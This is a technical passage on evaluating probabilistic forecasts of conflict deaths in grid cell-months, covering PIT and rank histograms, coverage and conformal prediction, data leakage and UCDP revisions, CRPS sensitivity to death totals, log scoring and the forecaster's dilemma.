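For a quiet month, F(−1) is 0 and F(0) is 0.99, so u falls anywhere between 0 and 0.99. For a violent month it falls between 0.99 and 1. If the forecasts are right, the values are uniform again. Code that copies the formula from *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, a study of Ebola forecasts, can produce values above 1, because that version starts from F(y) instead of F(y − 1).

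Randomised values change each time an evaluator runs the program. Czado, Gneiting and Held proposed a version in 2009 that needs no random numbers. It spreads each outcome's weight evenly from F(y − 1) to F(y) instead of placing it at one random point between them. *Association between respiratory hospital admissions and air quality in Portugal* applies this version to hospital admissions with a ten-bar histogram.

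Both repairs produce a flat histogram for a correct forecast, but for cell-months they also produce a nearly flat one for many incorrect forecasts. If a forecast gives every cell-month a 1% chance of violence, each quiet month spreads its weight over the range from 0 to 0.99, and each violent month falls in the last bar.

| True frequency of violence | Each of the first nine bars | Last bar |
|---|---|---|
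| 0 | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| 1% (as forecast) | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 9.9% | 10.9% |

If a forecast misses half the violence, the last bar of the histogram changes by less than a percentage point. What the forecast implies about the number of deaths also falls entirely within the top hundredth of the scale.

The hurdle design suggests a better check, which is to test the two parts separately. A reliability diagram can test the chance of any deaths. The evaluator can then take only the violent cell-months and compute the PIT from the non-zero part of each forecast,

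[F(y) − F(0)] / [1 − F(0)],

with either repair. If the forecast is right, these values are uniform, because the outcome in a violent month is a draw from the distribution of deaths given that there are any. A cell with a 3% risk has about 30 non-zero draws out of 1,000, enough for a rough value. A cell with a 0.2% risk has about two, and a cell with none gives no value at all, so the evaluator would have to report such cases separately.

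### Rank histograms and the China–Taiwan test

A rank histogram applies the same idea to draws. The evaluator sorts a forecast's draws from lowest to highest and records where the outcome falls among them. With M draws there are M + 1 possible positions. If the outcome behaves like one more draw, every position is equally likely, and the histogram over many forecasts is flat.

Zeros cause the same difficulty here as in the PIT. When 990 of 1,000 draws are zero and nobody dies, the outcome ties with 990 draws, and its rank could be anything from 1 to 991. Picking a rank at random from this range is the draw-based equivalent of the randomised PIT, and the histogram is just as insensitive.

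Conflict researchers adopted these tools late. In *Racing Horses*, Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt (2011) included a table comparing forecasting in several fields. Under tools that assess whole distributions, they listed rank histograms, CRPS and the PIT for weather forecasting and finance, but "none" for early warning of conflict. They complained that political scientists relied on point errors and, as a result, often chose the wrong model as the best.

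In 2014, Brandt and colleagues compared models on data from China and Taiwan and on simulated data from a process that switches between statistical regimes. They evaluated the forecasts with CRPS, rank histograms and sharpness plots (which show how concentrated the forecasts are). A non-linear vector autoregression, a model in which several series influence one another over time, forecast the China–Taiwan conflict best. But the real-world test covered only one pair of governments, so it does not show that rank histograms would separate good forecasts from bad ones on a map of cell-months where 99% of outcomes are zero.

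### Coverage and the pooled-history baseline

Prediction intervals seem to offer a simpler check. A 90% interval should contain the outcome 90% of the time, and the share of outcomes that the intervals actually contain is called their coverage.

A forecast of zero deaths everywhere has a 90% interval from 0 to 0. That interval contains the outcome in every cell-month without deaths and in none with deaths, so its coverage was about 99% in each test year. Judged on coverage alone, the forecast looks cautious, with intervals slightly wider than necessary. The interval score at least penalizes it in the months with deaths, in proportion to the size of each miss.

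Any forecast that puts the risk below 5%, even a perfect one, gives the same interval. If the true risk in each of 10,000 cell-months is 1%, the best possible forecast also has intervals of 0 to 0, which cover the 9,900 quiet months and miss all 100 violent ones. So neither zero coverage of violent months nor high coverage overall shows how good a forecast is.

Hegre and colleagues expect the 240-month baseline, which draws at random from the past death counts of the whole map, to be "well calibrated at a global level" but very poor for individual places. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* explains more generally that a forecaster who always issues the overall distribution of outcomes passes the PIT test, although she never distinguishes one case from another. In the example of 10,000 cell-months, the equivalent forecast is 1% everywhere. Its reliability diagram has a single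 point, exactly on the diagonal, but its discrimination is zero. An agency that used this forecast with a 2% threshold would act nowhere, even in the 100 cell-months with a 50% risk.

Even the baseline's overall calibration is doubtful for cells. About 0.5% of its draws are above zero, but 0.8% to 1.1% of cell-months in the six test years were violent. The baseline understated the overall risk by roughly a third to a half because violence became more widespread than in the preceding 20 years.

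A good forecast must be calibrated, meaning that events given a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time. But a forecaster can be calibrated without having any information about a particular place, so statisticians look for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

An evaluator can make the check more demanding by repeating it within groups defined only by what was known at the forecast origin, such as the country, the lead time, or whether a cell had any deaths in the past year. A good forecast should be calibrated in every group. The pooled baseline would fail, because violence is much more frequent in cells that have recently seen it. Christoffersen, whose work Brandt and colleagues describe, made a similar point about financial forecasts in 1998, showing that a model's intervals can be too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones. He also tested whether misses,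 the outcomes that fall outside the intervals, are independent. In conflict data they would probably cluster in time, since a cell with a miss in March is likely to have another in April.

Calibration does not require 90% coverage within groups defined by the outcome, such as violent months. The perfect forecaster in the example would fail any test of coverage among those months. A relief planner might still want that coverage if missing a violent month is much worse than preparing for one that never comes.

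### Conformal prediction for conflict deaths

*Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (Randahl, Williams and Hegre, 2025) presents a method that meets this demand. It builds on conformal prediction, which uses any model's past errors to put an interval around its point forecast. If 90% of past forecasts were within 15 deaths of the true count and the model now predicts 40, the 90% interval is 25 to 55. The 90% coverage is guaranteed only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

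This standard version has one error limit for all cases, and in conflict data the many quiet months largely determine it. Randahl and colleagues give each range of death counts its own limit:

1. Divide the past data into a training set and a calibration set, and train the model on the training set.
2. Forecast each case in the calibration set and record the size of the error.
3. Sort the errors into bins by the number of deaths that occurred.
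4. In each bin, find the limit below which 90% of the errors fall.
5. For a new case, go through the possible death counts and keep each one whose distance from the forecast is within the limit for its own bin.
6. Combine all the counts kept into the prediction set.

Suppose the error limits are 2 deaths for the zero bin, 12 for the bin from 1 to 20 and 60 for everything above 20. If the model forecasts 1 death, the method keeps 0 from the first bin, 1 to 13 from the second and 21 to 61 from the third. The prediction set has a gap from 14 to 20, which would puzzle many users. Randahl and colleagues suggest joining the pieces where such gaps matter, here into 0 to 61, which gives more coverage than requested.

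They tested the method on state-based deaths in country-months from 2000 to 2022, 86.7% of which had none. The deadliest 1% accounted for nearly 75% of all deaths. The point forecasts came from one of the VIEWS models, a random forest with 64 inputs, including 15 news topics. In each of 1,000 runs, they assigned 70% of the data at random to training, 20% to calibration and 10% to testing. These are the shares of outcomes that the 90% intervals contained, as Randahl and colleagues report them:

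| Method | All country-months | No deaths | Any deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 92% | 98% | 52% |
| Bin-conditional, 2 bins | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Bin-conditional, 7 bins | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Quantile regression | 99% | 100% | 89% |
| Negative binomial | 92% | 99% | 44% |
| Poisson | 90% | 99% | 32% |

The VIEWS organisers used the Poisson distribution to turn point forecasts into draws. Its intervals had exactly the right coverage overall but contained the outcome in only a third of violent country-months. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, for the reason given above. However, the standard conformal intervals, with similar overall coverage, contained the outcome in 52% of those country-months.

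The seven bins ran from zero deaths to 149 or more, and the method covered roughly 90% of the months in each. Quantile regression, which estimates the ends of the interval directly, did nearly as well for violent months but covered only 80% of those with 149 or more deaths. Coverage can still vary within a bin. In a simulation with skewed data and two bins, coverage in the upper bin was about right on average, but it was 100% in the lower half of that bin and 80% in the upper half. The same could happen in the top conflict bin, which groups a month with 150 deaths with one with 100,000.

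Making coverage even widens the intervals, and using more bins widens them further. According to the abstract, the increase is slight. The article shows the widths only in a graph, on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 8,000 deaths, where a small gap between two curves can represent hundreds of deaths.

With 90 percent coverage of quiet months, the prediction set leaves out zero in one peaceful country-month out of ten, so a user would expect deaths where none occur. The standard method makes this error in one out of fifty. If coverage of quiet cell-months were also exactly 90 percent, there would be about 15,600 such false alarms a year, around ten times the number of violent cell-months. A user could set a much higher coverage level for the zero bin, since the method allows different levels for different bins.

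Dividing the data at random probably makes all the methods look better than they are. A test month from the middle of a war has neighbouring months in the training and calibration sets, which no real forecaster would have. Randahl and colleagues call exchangeability a strong assumption that is unlikely to hold fully. They also ran a single test in time order and describe the results as similar, with slightly low coverage in the tails, but they do not report the figures.

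### Calibration evidence for grid cells

Published results for cell-months are mostly average scores and ranking measures. The 2020 revision of VIEWS relied on AUPR for its cell-level choices and compared average predicted probability with observed conflict at the country level. The coverage figures from Randahl and colleagues are also for countries.

The official scores of the 2023/24 challenge include no separate calibration check. Hegre and colleagues want to reward calibration, among other qualities, and rely on CRPS and the interval score to do so. Both scores reward it, but each combines it with sharpness in a single number. A team could rank well on CRPS even if its stated risks for quiet places were several times too low.

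The organisers have published all the submitted forecasts, so anyone can run the missing checks. For a reliability diagram, the share of non-zero draws serves as the forecast probability of violence. A simpler check is to count how many cell-months turned violent among those for which a team submitted 1,000 zeros. If the true risk in each of 10,000 quiet cell-months is one in 5,000, a team whose draws match that risk will submit only zeros for about 8,200 of them, and one or two of those should turn violent. Twenty would mean that the team's model badly underestimates the risk in places with no recent violence, where early warning is most useful.

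## Test periods, data cut-offs and revised outcomes

A good score is evidence of forecasting skill only if the model had no access, direct or indirect, to the outcomes used to score it. Evaluators therefore either keep a past period, called a test window, out of training or score forecasts of months that had not yet happened when the forecasts were submitted. But information from later months can slip into a model without its builders noticing, and UCDP keeps revising its death counts after the forecasts are in.

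### Why a random split fails

Researchers in many fields test a model on a random fifth of their cases. With cell-months, this makes the test far too easy. The months before and after a test month in the same cell each have an 80% chance of being in the training data, so at least one of them is there 96% of the time. On average, the training data also include six or seven of the eight surrounding cells for the test month itself. The model then only has to fill in April from March and May of the same war, while a real forecaster in January has data for neither. Removing the April case from the training data doesn't hide April's deaths from the model, because they are also an input for May and later months.

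Conflict forecasters split the data by date. The last month of data a forecast may use is its forecast origin, and the number of months from the origin to the month being forecast is its lead time.

### A forecast for December 2018

In the VIEWS challenge, forecasts for 2018 could use data up to October 2017, so lead times ranged from 3 months for January to 14 months for December. This copies the gap in the true-future test, in which teams had data up to April 2024 and forecast July 2024 to June 2025. The gap was realistic because, according to Högbladh, UCDP extracts its monthly data on the 20th. April's records therefore could not have been out before 20 May, and PRIO closed submissions on 23 June.

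Mittermaier and colleagues trained a separate model for each lead time. The model for December 2018 was trained on pairs that match one month's inputs with the deaths in the same cell 14 months later. The latest deaths it may use are from October 2017, so the latest inputs it can be trained on are from August 2016. Inputs from October 2017 cannot be used for training because they would be paired with deaths in December 2018, the month being forecast.

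| Month forecast | Lead time | Latest inputs in a training pair | Months of training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 3 | July 2017 | 331 |
| June 2018 | 8 | February 2017 | 326 |
| December 2018 | 14 | August 2016 | 320 |

The data start in January 1990 and contain 334 months, so the December model loses only about 4% of them, but these are the most recent. The model still receives the October 2017 values as inputs for the forecast, so its information about where people are fighting is current. Its estimate of how fighting develops over 14 months is older, and a war that changed in nature in 2017 would hardly affect that estimate.

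VIEWS's *TimePartitioning*, a page of the project's software documentation, calls this method step-shifting and illustrates it for a single place. The models were trained on outcomes from January 1990 to December 2012 and forecast the logarithm of deaths from January 2013. Converted back to deaths, the forecasts were about 25 for January from the one-month model, 22 for February from the two-month model and 21 for March from the three-month model. All three use data only up to December 2012. The one-month model's forecast for February, which could also use January's data, was close to zero. Reporting the one-month forecasts as a three-month outlook would give the February and March forecasts data from after December 2012, which the outlook could not have used.

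VIEWS divides its data into three periods. Modellers train on the first, use the second (the calibration period) to tune settings and decide how much weight each model gets in a combined forecast, and then retrain on the first two before forecasting the third. Each case belongs to the period that contains the month of its outcome, so no outcome counts in two periods. For example, a case with inputs from 2012 and an outcome in 2013 belongs to the period that contains 2013.

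### One origin or several

The simplest test uses a single origin. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* scores its model on the twelve months from August 2024 to July 2025 and trains it on all earlier data. The result depends heavily on what happened in those months. A rolling-origin test repeats the exercise from several successive origins. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) uses four origins, six months apart. The first uses data up to December 2021 to forecast January to June 2022. The challenge's past windows have six origins, one each October from 2017 to 2022.

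Forecasts that start the month after the data end are less useful in practice, because the data are published late. UCDP would have released its December 2021 records only after about 20 January 2022, when most of the first forecast month was over. *The geometry of conflict* also compares its model, built afterwards, with forecasts that VIEWS had issued live. This may favour the new model, which was not limited by late or provisional data. However, the VIEWS model was optimised for forecasts up to 36 months ahead, and the comparison covers only six months.

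Modellers must also decide how much history to train on at each origin. The documentation of macroforecast, a forecasting software package, describes an expanding window that grows with every origin, a window of fixed length that slides forward, and a period that stays the same. Mittermaier and colleagues used an expanding window, retraining on all available data for each test year. For tuning, they used a sliding five-year window.

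Violence is so rare that the choice between a sliding and an expanding window matters. Fewer than 0.4% of cell-months up to October 2017 had deaths, so the full history contains at most about 17,500 violent cases. Five years at that rate would contain about 3,100. A sliding window adapts faster when wars change but leaves few cases from which to estimate the largest death tolls. An expanding window includes more cases, though many come from wars that ended decades ago.

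### Scores by month, by lead time and by forecast

In a rolling test, a model can forecast the same month several times, and there are three ways to group the results. VIEWS built all three into views-evaluation, the code library the project uses to score its models. Suppose a model makes three forecasts, each covering three months, and a massacre happens in April. The table shows hypothetical CRPS values for these forecasts.

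| Data end in | February | March | April | May | June | Average of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | | | 0.40 |
| February | | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | | 0.37 |
| March | | | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Average of the month | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |

Each row gives the score of a whole forecast, which is what its user would care about. The columns show that April was the hardest month to forecast. The diagonals give the score by lead time: 0.33 at one month, 0.37 at two months and 0.40 at three months. Accuracy falls with lead time here only because of April, so three forecast origins a month apart provide much less evidence than three separate wars would.

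The overall average of 0.37 depends on when in the test period the massacre happened. It happened in April, which all three forecasts cover. Had it happened in February, which only one forecast covers, a model with the same ability would have averaged about 0.18. Evaluators can avoid this by averaging scores within each month first, then across months.

Each month in the challenge is forecast only once, so the effects of lead time and season can't be separated. In the six past windows, January is always 3 months ahead and December always 14. If December's forecasts score badly, the cause could be the long lead time or a seasonal offensive. The true-future test helps a little, since its January is 9 months ahead. Monthly origins from October 2017 to October 2022 would separate the two effects, but would require 61 rounds of training instead of six.

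### Six past years and one future year

Hegre and colleagues asked for both kinds of test because each makes up for a weakness in the other. The past windows contain 943,920 cell-months from six quite different years. The organisers expected scores to vary considerably over time, and one or two wars could have decided a ranking based on a single year.

The past windows are a weaker test because the teams already had the outcomes. The organisers supplied a separate set of input data for each of the seven windows. The set for 2019 included the deaths of 2018, and the set for the future window included everything up to April 2024. A team could follow the cut-offs in every model run and still choose, from dozens of versions, the one that did best on 2018 to 2023.

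In the true-future test, nobody could adjust a forecast to fit the outcomes, because PRIO published the forecasts on a public dashboard before UCDP had released any outcome data. PRIO planned to update the scores every month from August 2024. The design also protects against mistakes that the teams did not know about. However, the test has only 157,320 cell-months, all from one year and one forecast origin, and the full result takes more than a year to arrive. Luck can still affect the ranking, since the best of 23 models in one year is likely to be lucky as well as good.

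The organisers decided to give the two tests about equal weight, so a month in the true-future window counts about six times as much as a month in the past windows. This seems reasonable because the past is much easier to overfit, but it means that one war in 2024 or 2025 could determine much of the final result.

### How the future leaks in

Leakage is the use, usually accidental, of information that a forecaster could not have had at the forecast origin. The most familiar kind is tuning a model on the test years. Mittermaier and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their settings once, on data up to October 2017, before the first test window. They also penalised settings that did much better on training data than on held-out data, subtracting half the difference from the held-out score. A setting that scores 0.60 on training data and 0.40 on held-out data gets 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30,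 so it ranks below one that scores 0.42 and 0.38, which gets 0.36.

Smaller decisions are harder to keep independent of the test data. Mittermaier and colleagues chose between regional and area-wide models by their scores in the previous three years, which is legitimate. But if they chose three years by comparing it with other lengths on the test years, they slightly tuned their model selection to those years.

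When many researchers compare models on the same test period, the best score can partly reflect chance. von der Maase scored his neural network against published VIEWS results from 2020 and left out the Middle East to match their coverage. A fixed benchmark makes results comparable, but every later researcher can see the score to beat. Suppose 20 models are equally good and their scores on a test period differ by chance with a standard deviation of 1%. The best of them will look almost 2% better than the average and is the most likely to be published.

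Predictor data can also arrive late. National statistics for 2017 come out well into 2018, and agencies often revise them later. A dataset assembled in 2023 still has a number in the row for October 2017, so a model tested on that row uses an input that did not exist at the time. Evaluators can shift each predictor by its usual publication delay, but they need an archive of old versions to undo the revisions.

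Imputation, or filling in missing values, leaks information when it uses the whole dataset. If a program estimates a missing value for 2016 using data that include the test year, 2018, the training data will contain information from that year. If the estimate also uses the outcome variable, the filled-in value can directly reveal the outcome being forecast.

The best-known case of leakage comes from research on civil war. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, examined 12 studies that predicted civil war and had published complete code and data. Four reported that complex machine-learning models clearly beat logistic regression, and all four had leakage. In three, the leakage came from a dataset in which missing values had been filled in for the training and test cases together. The fourth used predictors that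 were close stand-ins for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression. The article also counted 294 papers affected by leakage across 17 fields.

In 2024 they and a larger group of researchers published REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions for studies that use machine learning. The four faulty studies used older models to predict civil war in whole countries, so they are not evidence against current forecasts for cell-months. But they show that leakage can account for a complex model's entire advantage, and that peer reviewers missed it.

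UCDP's threshold of 25 deaths in a calendar year leaks information about the future into the data, even when the training and test periods are split by date. Once two warring parties have reached the threshold in any year, the yearly dataset also includes their quieter years. Suppose two new rebel groups each killed five people in October 2017, then one killed 60 in 2018 and the other gave up. A dataset assembled in 2024 includes the October clashes of the first group but not those of the second. Small clashes by new groups will therefore look like a better warning to anyone training and testing a model on these data than they were to anyone watching at the time. The effect on the average score is probably small, because established conflicts produce most of the deaths. It would be larger for new conflicts, where early warning matters most.

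UCDP's monthly releases partly solve this problem because they show which data forecasters could have used at the time. However, they start in January 2018 and have covered the whole world only since October 2020, so researchers can't use them to recreate the data available for the 2018 test window.

### Monthly records and yearly records

UCDP publishes preliminary figures, called candidate data, every month and a checked dataset once a year. Högbladh explains that the monthly version has looser rules so that it can appear quickly. It includes events that probably meet the definition but need more research, and the 25-death threshold does not apply. Coders flag the doubtful events. One flag marks death counts that are likely to change, for instance after a large attack or when a source gives only a total for several clashes. Others mark events where the type of violence, the warring parties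 or the location is uncertain.

An event can drop out of the challenge if coders change its type. If they first record 40 deaths as state-based and later decide that the army was killing civilians, the outcome for that cell-month falls from 40 to zero. An event that runs from late January into February appears in both monthly files, so adding up the files without removing duplicates counts its deaths twice.

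The challenge's inputs and outcomes both mix checked yearly data with preliminary candidate data. For the past windows, the organisers had yearly data throughout. For the true-future test, the records for January to April 2024 were candidate data, so the baseline that uses the last 12 months had eight checked months and four preliminary ones. The outcomes were also preliminary when PRIO began scoring. The organisers planned their full evaluation for the autumn of 2025, but the yearly dataset then ended in December 2024 and covered only half of the window. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* also used preliminary outcomes for the last seven months of its test.

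Högbladh's codebook does not put a figure on the usual size of the revisions, but the effect of a given revision on a year's scores is easy to calculate. These are the changes for a forecast of zero deaths everywhere, stored as 1,000 draws:

| Revision to the record | CRPS | Interval score | Binned log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell-month goes from 200 deaths to 300 | +0.0006 | +0.013 | none |
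| 100 cell-months with one death each go to zero | −0.0006 | −0.013 | −0.006 |
| One cell-month goes from 120,000 deaths to 108,000 | −0.076 | −1.5 | none |

CRPS and the interval score depend on the number of deaths, while this forecast's log score depends only on the number of violent cell-months. Dropping many tiny conflicts from the yearly data would therefore hardly affect CRPS but could matter for the log score, which averages only 0.09 to 0.12. If a tenth of the violent cell-months disappeared, the log score would fall by about 0.01.

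Rankings are often more stable than scores, because an upward revision worsens the score of every forecast whose median was too low. In the cell that went from 200 to 300 deaths, if a rival forecast gave a 10% chance to a toll above 200 and the same chance to one above 300, each extra death adds 0.9² = 0.81 to its penalty and removes 0.1² = 0.01, a net rise of 0.80. The zero forecast's penalty rises by 1 per death, so the gap between them changes by only 0.20 per death.

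Mittermaier and colleagues report that their best models beat the best baseline by 0.007 on average. At 0.20 per death, revisions would have to total about 5,500 deaths in one year, all in the same direction, to close that gap. But two of their models differed by only 0.0001 in 2019, and a revision of about 80 deaths could reverse their order. A ranking of closely matched models is therefore provisional until the yearly data are released, and reports of it should give the UCDP version used.

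### Counting error in deaths

Even the yearly figures are estimates. *The underreported death toll of wars*, which appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2026, tries to measure how far they might be from the true numbers. According to the preprint, Vesco, Randahl, Hegre, Högbladh and Yilmaz held a workshop with 15 UCDP coders, and 13 coders then completed a questionnaire in May and June 2023. For 19 recorded death tolls, from 0 to 100,000, they estimated how likely the true number was to fall in various ranges. For an event recorded as 13 deaths in a well-documented war, one coder gave a 64% chance that the true number was 13, a 19% chance that it was between 14 and 24, and a 12% chance that it was between 4 and 12.

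The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the uncertainty for any recorded number. On average, the coders believed an event recorded as one death had really killed about two people, and one recorded as 100 had killed about 130. Above about 23,000 deaths, they thought UCDP slightly overcounted. Some of the uncertainty comes from the coding rules. When a news report says that "many" people died, coders enter 3, following a conversion table in UCDP's codebook. In the challenge's log score, such an event by itself falls in the bin for 3 to 5 deaths, whatever the real toll was.

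These corrections depend on how the deaths are spread across events. A cell-month with 100 recorded deaths would go up to about 130 if they all occurred in one event, and to about 200 if they occurred in 100 separate events. Both cases are scored as 100 deaths. Suppose one model forecasts 100 deaths with certainty and another forecasts 150 with certainty. On the recorded figure, the first has a CRPS of 0 and the second has a CRPS of 50. If the true number is 130, they score 30 and 20, and if it is 200, they score 100 and 50, so the second model has the better score in both cases.

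The survey measures the beliefs of 13 people from the same team, who could all be wrong in the same direction. Mittermaier and colleagues cite Nils Weidmann's comparison with military records from Afghanistan as evidence that the recorded locations and death counts are accurate enough for cell-month forecasts. Events that never enter the dataset are a bigger worry. *The underreported death toll of wars* cites the same comparison for the finding that only 53% of events appeared in both sources. The survey does not cover missing events, so its corrections cannot turn a cell wrongly recorded as peaceful into a violent one.

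The researchers have released an R package, uncertainUCDP, that generates plausible true death tolls for any recorded event. An evaluator could use it to produce 1,000 alternative versions of a test year and count how often each model ranks first. This would test how sensitive the rankings are to errors in individual events, but drawing the errors independently would let many of them cancel out, whereas real errors are often shared across events. At the workshop, the coders discussed Ethiopia as an example of a war where information is missing, biased or unreliable, and the largest death tolls of 2021 and 2022 in the challenge's test area come from there.

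## What the average score responds to

The largest death tolls matter so much because CRPS counts in deaths. A forecast of no deaths scores y when y people die, because its gap from the outcome is 1 from 0 to y and 0 beyond, so

Mean CRPS = (total deaths) / (number of cell-months).

The zero forecast's score of 0.1444 in 2018, multiplied by 157,320 cell-months, therefore stands for about 22,700 deaths.

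The binned log score of the same forecast depends only on the share s of cell-months that are violent. It is 0.0143 in a quiet cell-month and 9.98 in a violent one, so

Mean binned log score = 0.0143 + 9.967 × s.

In 2023 there were 1,683 violent cell-months, so s was 1.07% and the score 0.121. Running both formulas backwards gives the deaths and the violent cell-months in every test year:

| Year | Deaths | Violent cell-months | CRPS, always zero | CRPS, tree model | Gain | Gain as a share |
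|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 22,700 | 1,220 | 0.1444 | 0.1300 | 0.0144 | 10.0% |
| 2019 | 18,200 | 1,260 | 0.1154 | 0.1010 | 0.0144 | 12.5% |
| 2020 | 20,800 | 1,470 | 0.1319 | 0.1180 | 0.0139 | 10.5% |
| 2021 | 147,800 | 1,650 | 0.9398 | 0.9246 | 0.0152 | 1.6% |
| 2022 | 179,000 | 1,670 | 1.1375 | 1.1274 | 0.0101 | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 35,200 | 1,680 | 0.2236 | 0.2147 | 0.0089 | 4.0% |

The tree model that Mittermaier and colleagues trained on the whole test area has a yearly CRPS equal to the number of deaths per cell-month minus a small amount, between 0.009 and 0.015. They report a correlation of 0.99998 between its CRPS and total deaths across the six years. A high correlation is easy to get when two of the six years have several times as many deaths as the rest. The 12-month baseline reaches 0.965, even though its 2023 score was more than twice that of the zero forecast. But the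 yearly scores in the table also show how closely the tree model's CRPS follows deaths. Its log score mostly follows the number of violent cell-months, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.64 for deaths.

Raw scores from different years therefore can't be meaningfully compared. The tree model's CRPS was 11 times higher in 2022 than in 2019 because ten times as many people died. Percentage gains have a similar problem. A gain of 0.0144 was a 12.5% improvement in 2019, but a slightly larger gain was only a 1.6% improvement in 2021, when the denominator included a month of massacres that no model predicted. Averaging over all six years doesn't help much either, since 2021 and 2022 make up 77% of the zero forecast's average.

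A huge death toll doesn't affect the ranking if every model misses it by the same margin, but small differences in how models forecast that one cell can outweigh everything else. One cell had about 120,000 deaths in October 2022. A forecast that gave this cell a 1% chance of 120,000 deaths in every month of 2022, and gave every other cell no chance of any deaths, would have an October penalty of 120,000 × 0.99² for the cell, which is 2,388 less than the zero forecast's. If the cell had no deaths in the other eleven months, the false alarms would add 12 to the penalty in each of them. The net gain is 2,256 deaths, or 0.014 per cell-month, compared with the tree model's gain of 0.010 that year from the whole map.

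### Taking logarithms first

One remedy is to shrink the large numbers before scoring. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) argue for this in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, which deals with epidemics, where counts also range over several orders of magnitude. They add 1 to both the forecast and the outcome, take natural logarithms, and then compute the CRPS.

Taking the logarithm of the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS gives a score close to a relative error, so forecasting 200 when the answer is 100 is penalized about as much as forecasting 2,000 when it is 1,000. For a process that grows exponentially, the score also measures the error in the forecast growth rate. If the standard deviation of the outcome is proportional to its mean, the expected score of a perfect forecaster does not depend on the size of the outcome. The score stays proper because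 applying the same fixed, increasing function to forecast and outcome only changes the quantity being forecast. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself instead makes the score improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues where the true spread was 1, that version gave the best expected score to a forecast with a spread of 0.9.

Scoring on a logarithmic scale noticeably changed the rankings of seven models that forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations from March 2021 to December 2022, although the combined forecast stayed on top. The logarithmic scale penalized models more for missing the start of a wave and less for overshooting after a peak. Early warning of conflict similarly puts more weight on catching the start of violence than on avoiding overestimates after a peak.

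If counts were log-transformed, a forecast of zero would score ln(y + 1), where y is the number of deaths. That is 1.8 for 5 deaths and 11.7 for 120,000. If the other violent cell-months of 2022 had an average score of 1.8, the October cell would supply 0.4% of the year's total score instead of two-thirds.

The price is a new arbitrary choice. Zero has no logarithm, so the evaluator has to add something to every count, and the amount decides how much a small clash weighs against a battle. These are the zero forecast's scores:

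| Added to each count | 5 deaths | 500 deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.5 | 13.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 9.7 |
| No logarithm | 5 | 500 | 100 |

Bosse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the added amount makes little difference once the count is more than five times that amount. The median violent cell-month has 5 deaths, so even with an addition of 1, the choice matters for about half of violent cell-months. When Bosse and colleagues added 0.001 to the COVID-19 counts, the smallest locations got the largest weight.

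This was one reason Hegre and colleagues returned to raw counts for the 2023/24 challenge. Their other reason, that raw counts reward models that forecast above zero, is stronger for single-number forecasts than for distributions. If a cell has a 1% chance of 120 deaths and otherwise none, the best single number under squared error on raw counts is the mean, 1.2. On the logarithmic scale, it is the mean of the logarithms, which converts back to 0.05 deaths. With a full distribution and a proper score, a forecaster does best on either scale by reporting the 1% chance.

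The more serious objection to the logarithmic scale is that it treats the difference between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths the same as the difference between 9 and 99, though the first matters more to an aid agency that has to feed and shelter people. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge the argument that the places with the most cases deserve the most weight, and recommend logged scores as a complement to raw ones. Hegre and colleagues left open adding a logged version later. Reporting both would be sensible, since a model that ranks first only on raw counts may owe its rank to one or two cells.

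### Scoring only the violent cells

Since 99% of cell-months are quiet, an evaluator might want to drop them and score the models only where people died. The organisers of the 2020–21 competition did something similar when they reported errors separately for places where violence rose, fell or stayed about the same.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show why this goes wrong. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared three forecasters. The "perfect" forecaster knew the mean of each outcome's distribution. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall distribution. The "extremist" knew the same means as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to each, when each outcome's distribution had a standard deviation of 1.

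| Forecast | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, outcomes in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist was by far the worst overall and the best on the extreme outcomes. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe is a good strategy. They also show that if the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, a dishonest forecast scores best on average. A forecaster who believes the distribution g(y) should report one proportional to w(y) × g(y). When only violent months count, w is 0 for no deaths and 1 otherwise, so she should give zero deaths no probability.

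For example, suppose each of 10,000 cell-months has a 1% chance of 100 deaths, and 100 of them turn violent.

| Forecast for every cell-month | CRPS, violent months only | CRPS, all months | CRPS, thresholds from 50 deaths up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of 100 deaths | 98.01 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| 100 deaths, for certain | 0 | 99.00 | 49.50 |
| No deaths, for certain | 100 | 1.00 | 0.500 |

If only violent months are scored, the forecast that predicts a massacre everywhere gets a perfect score. The accurate forecast scores very badly, because it gave a 1% chance to a massacre that happened in every scored case. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma (2023)* describes the same bias, in which even calibrated forecasts appear to have given extreme events too little probability once the evaluator selects cases by outcome.

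The distortion can produce nonsensical results. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US inflation and economic growth from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best over all quarters did worse than a simple baseline on the most extreme tenth of quarters. On that tenth, all four models also seemed to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

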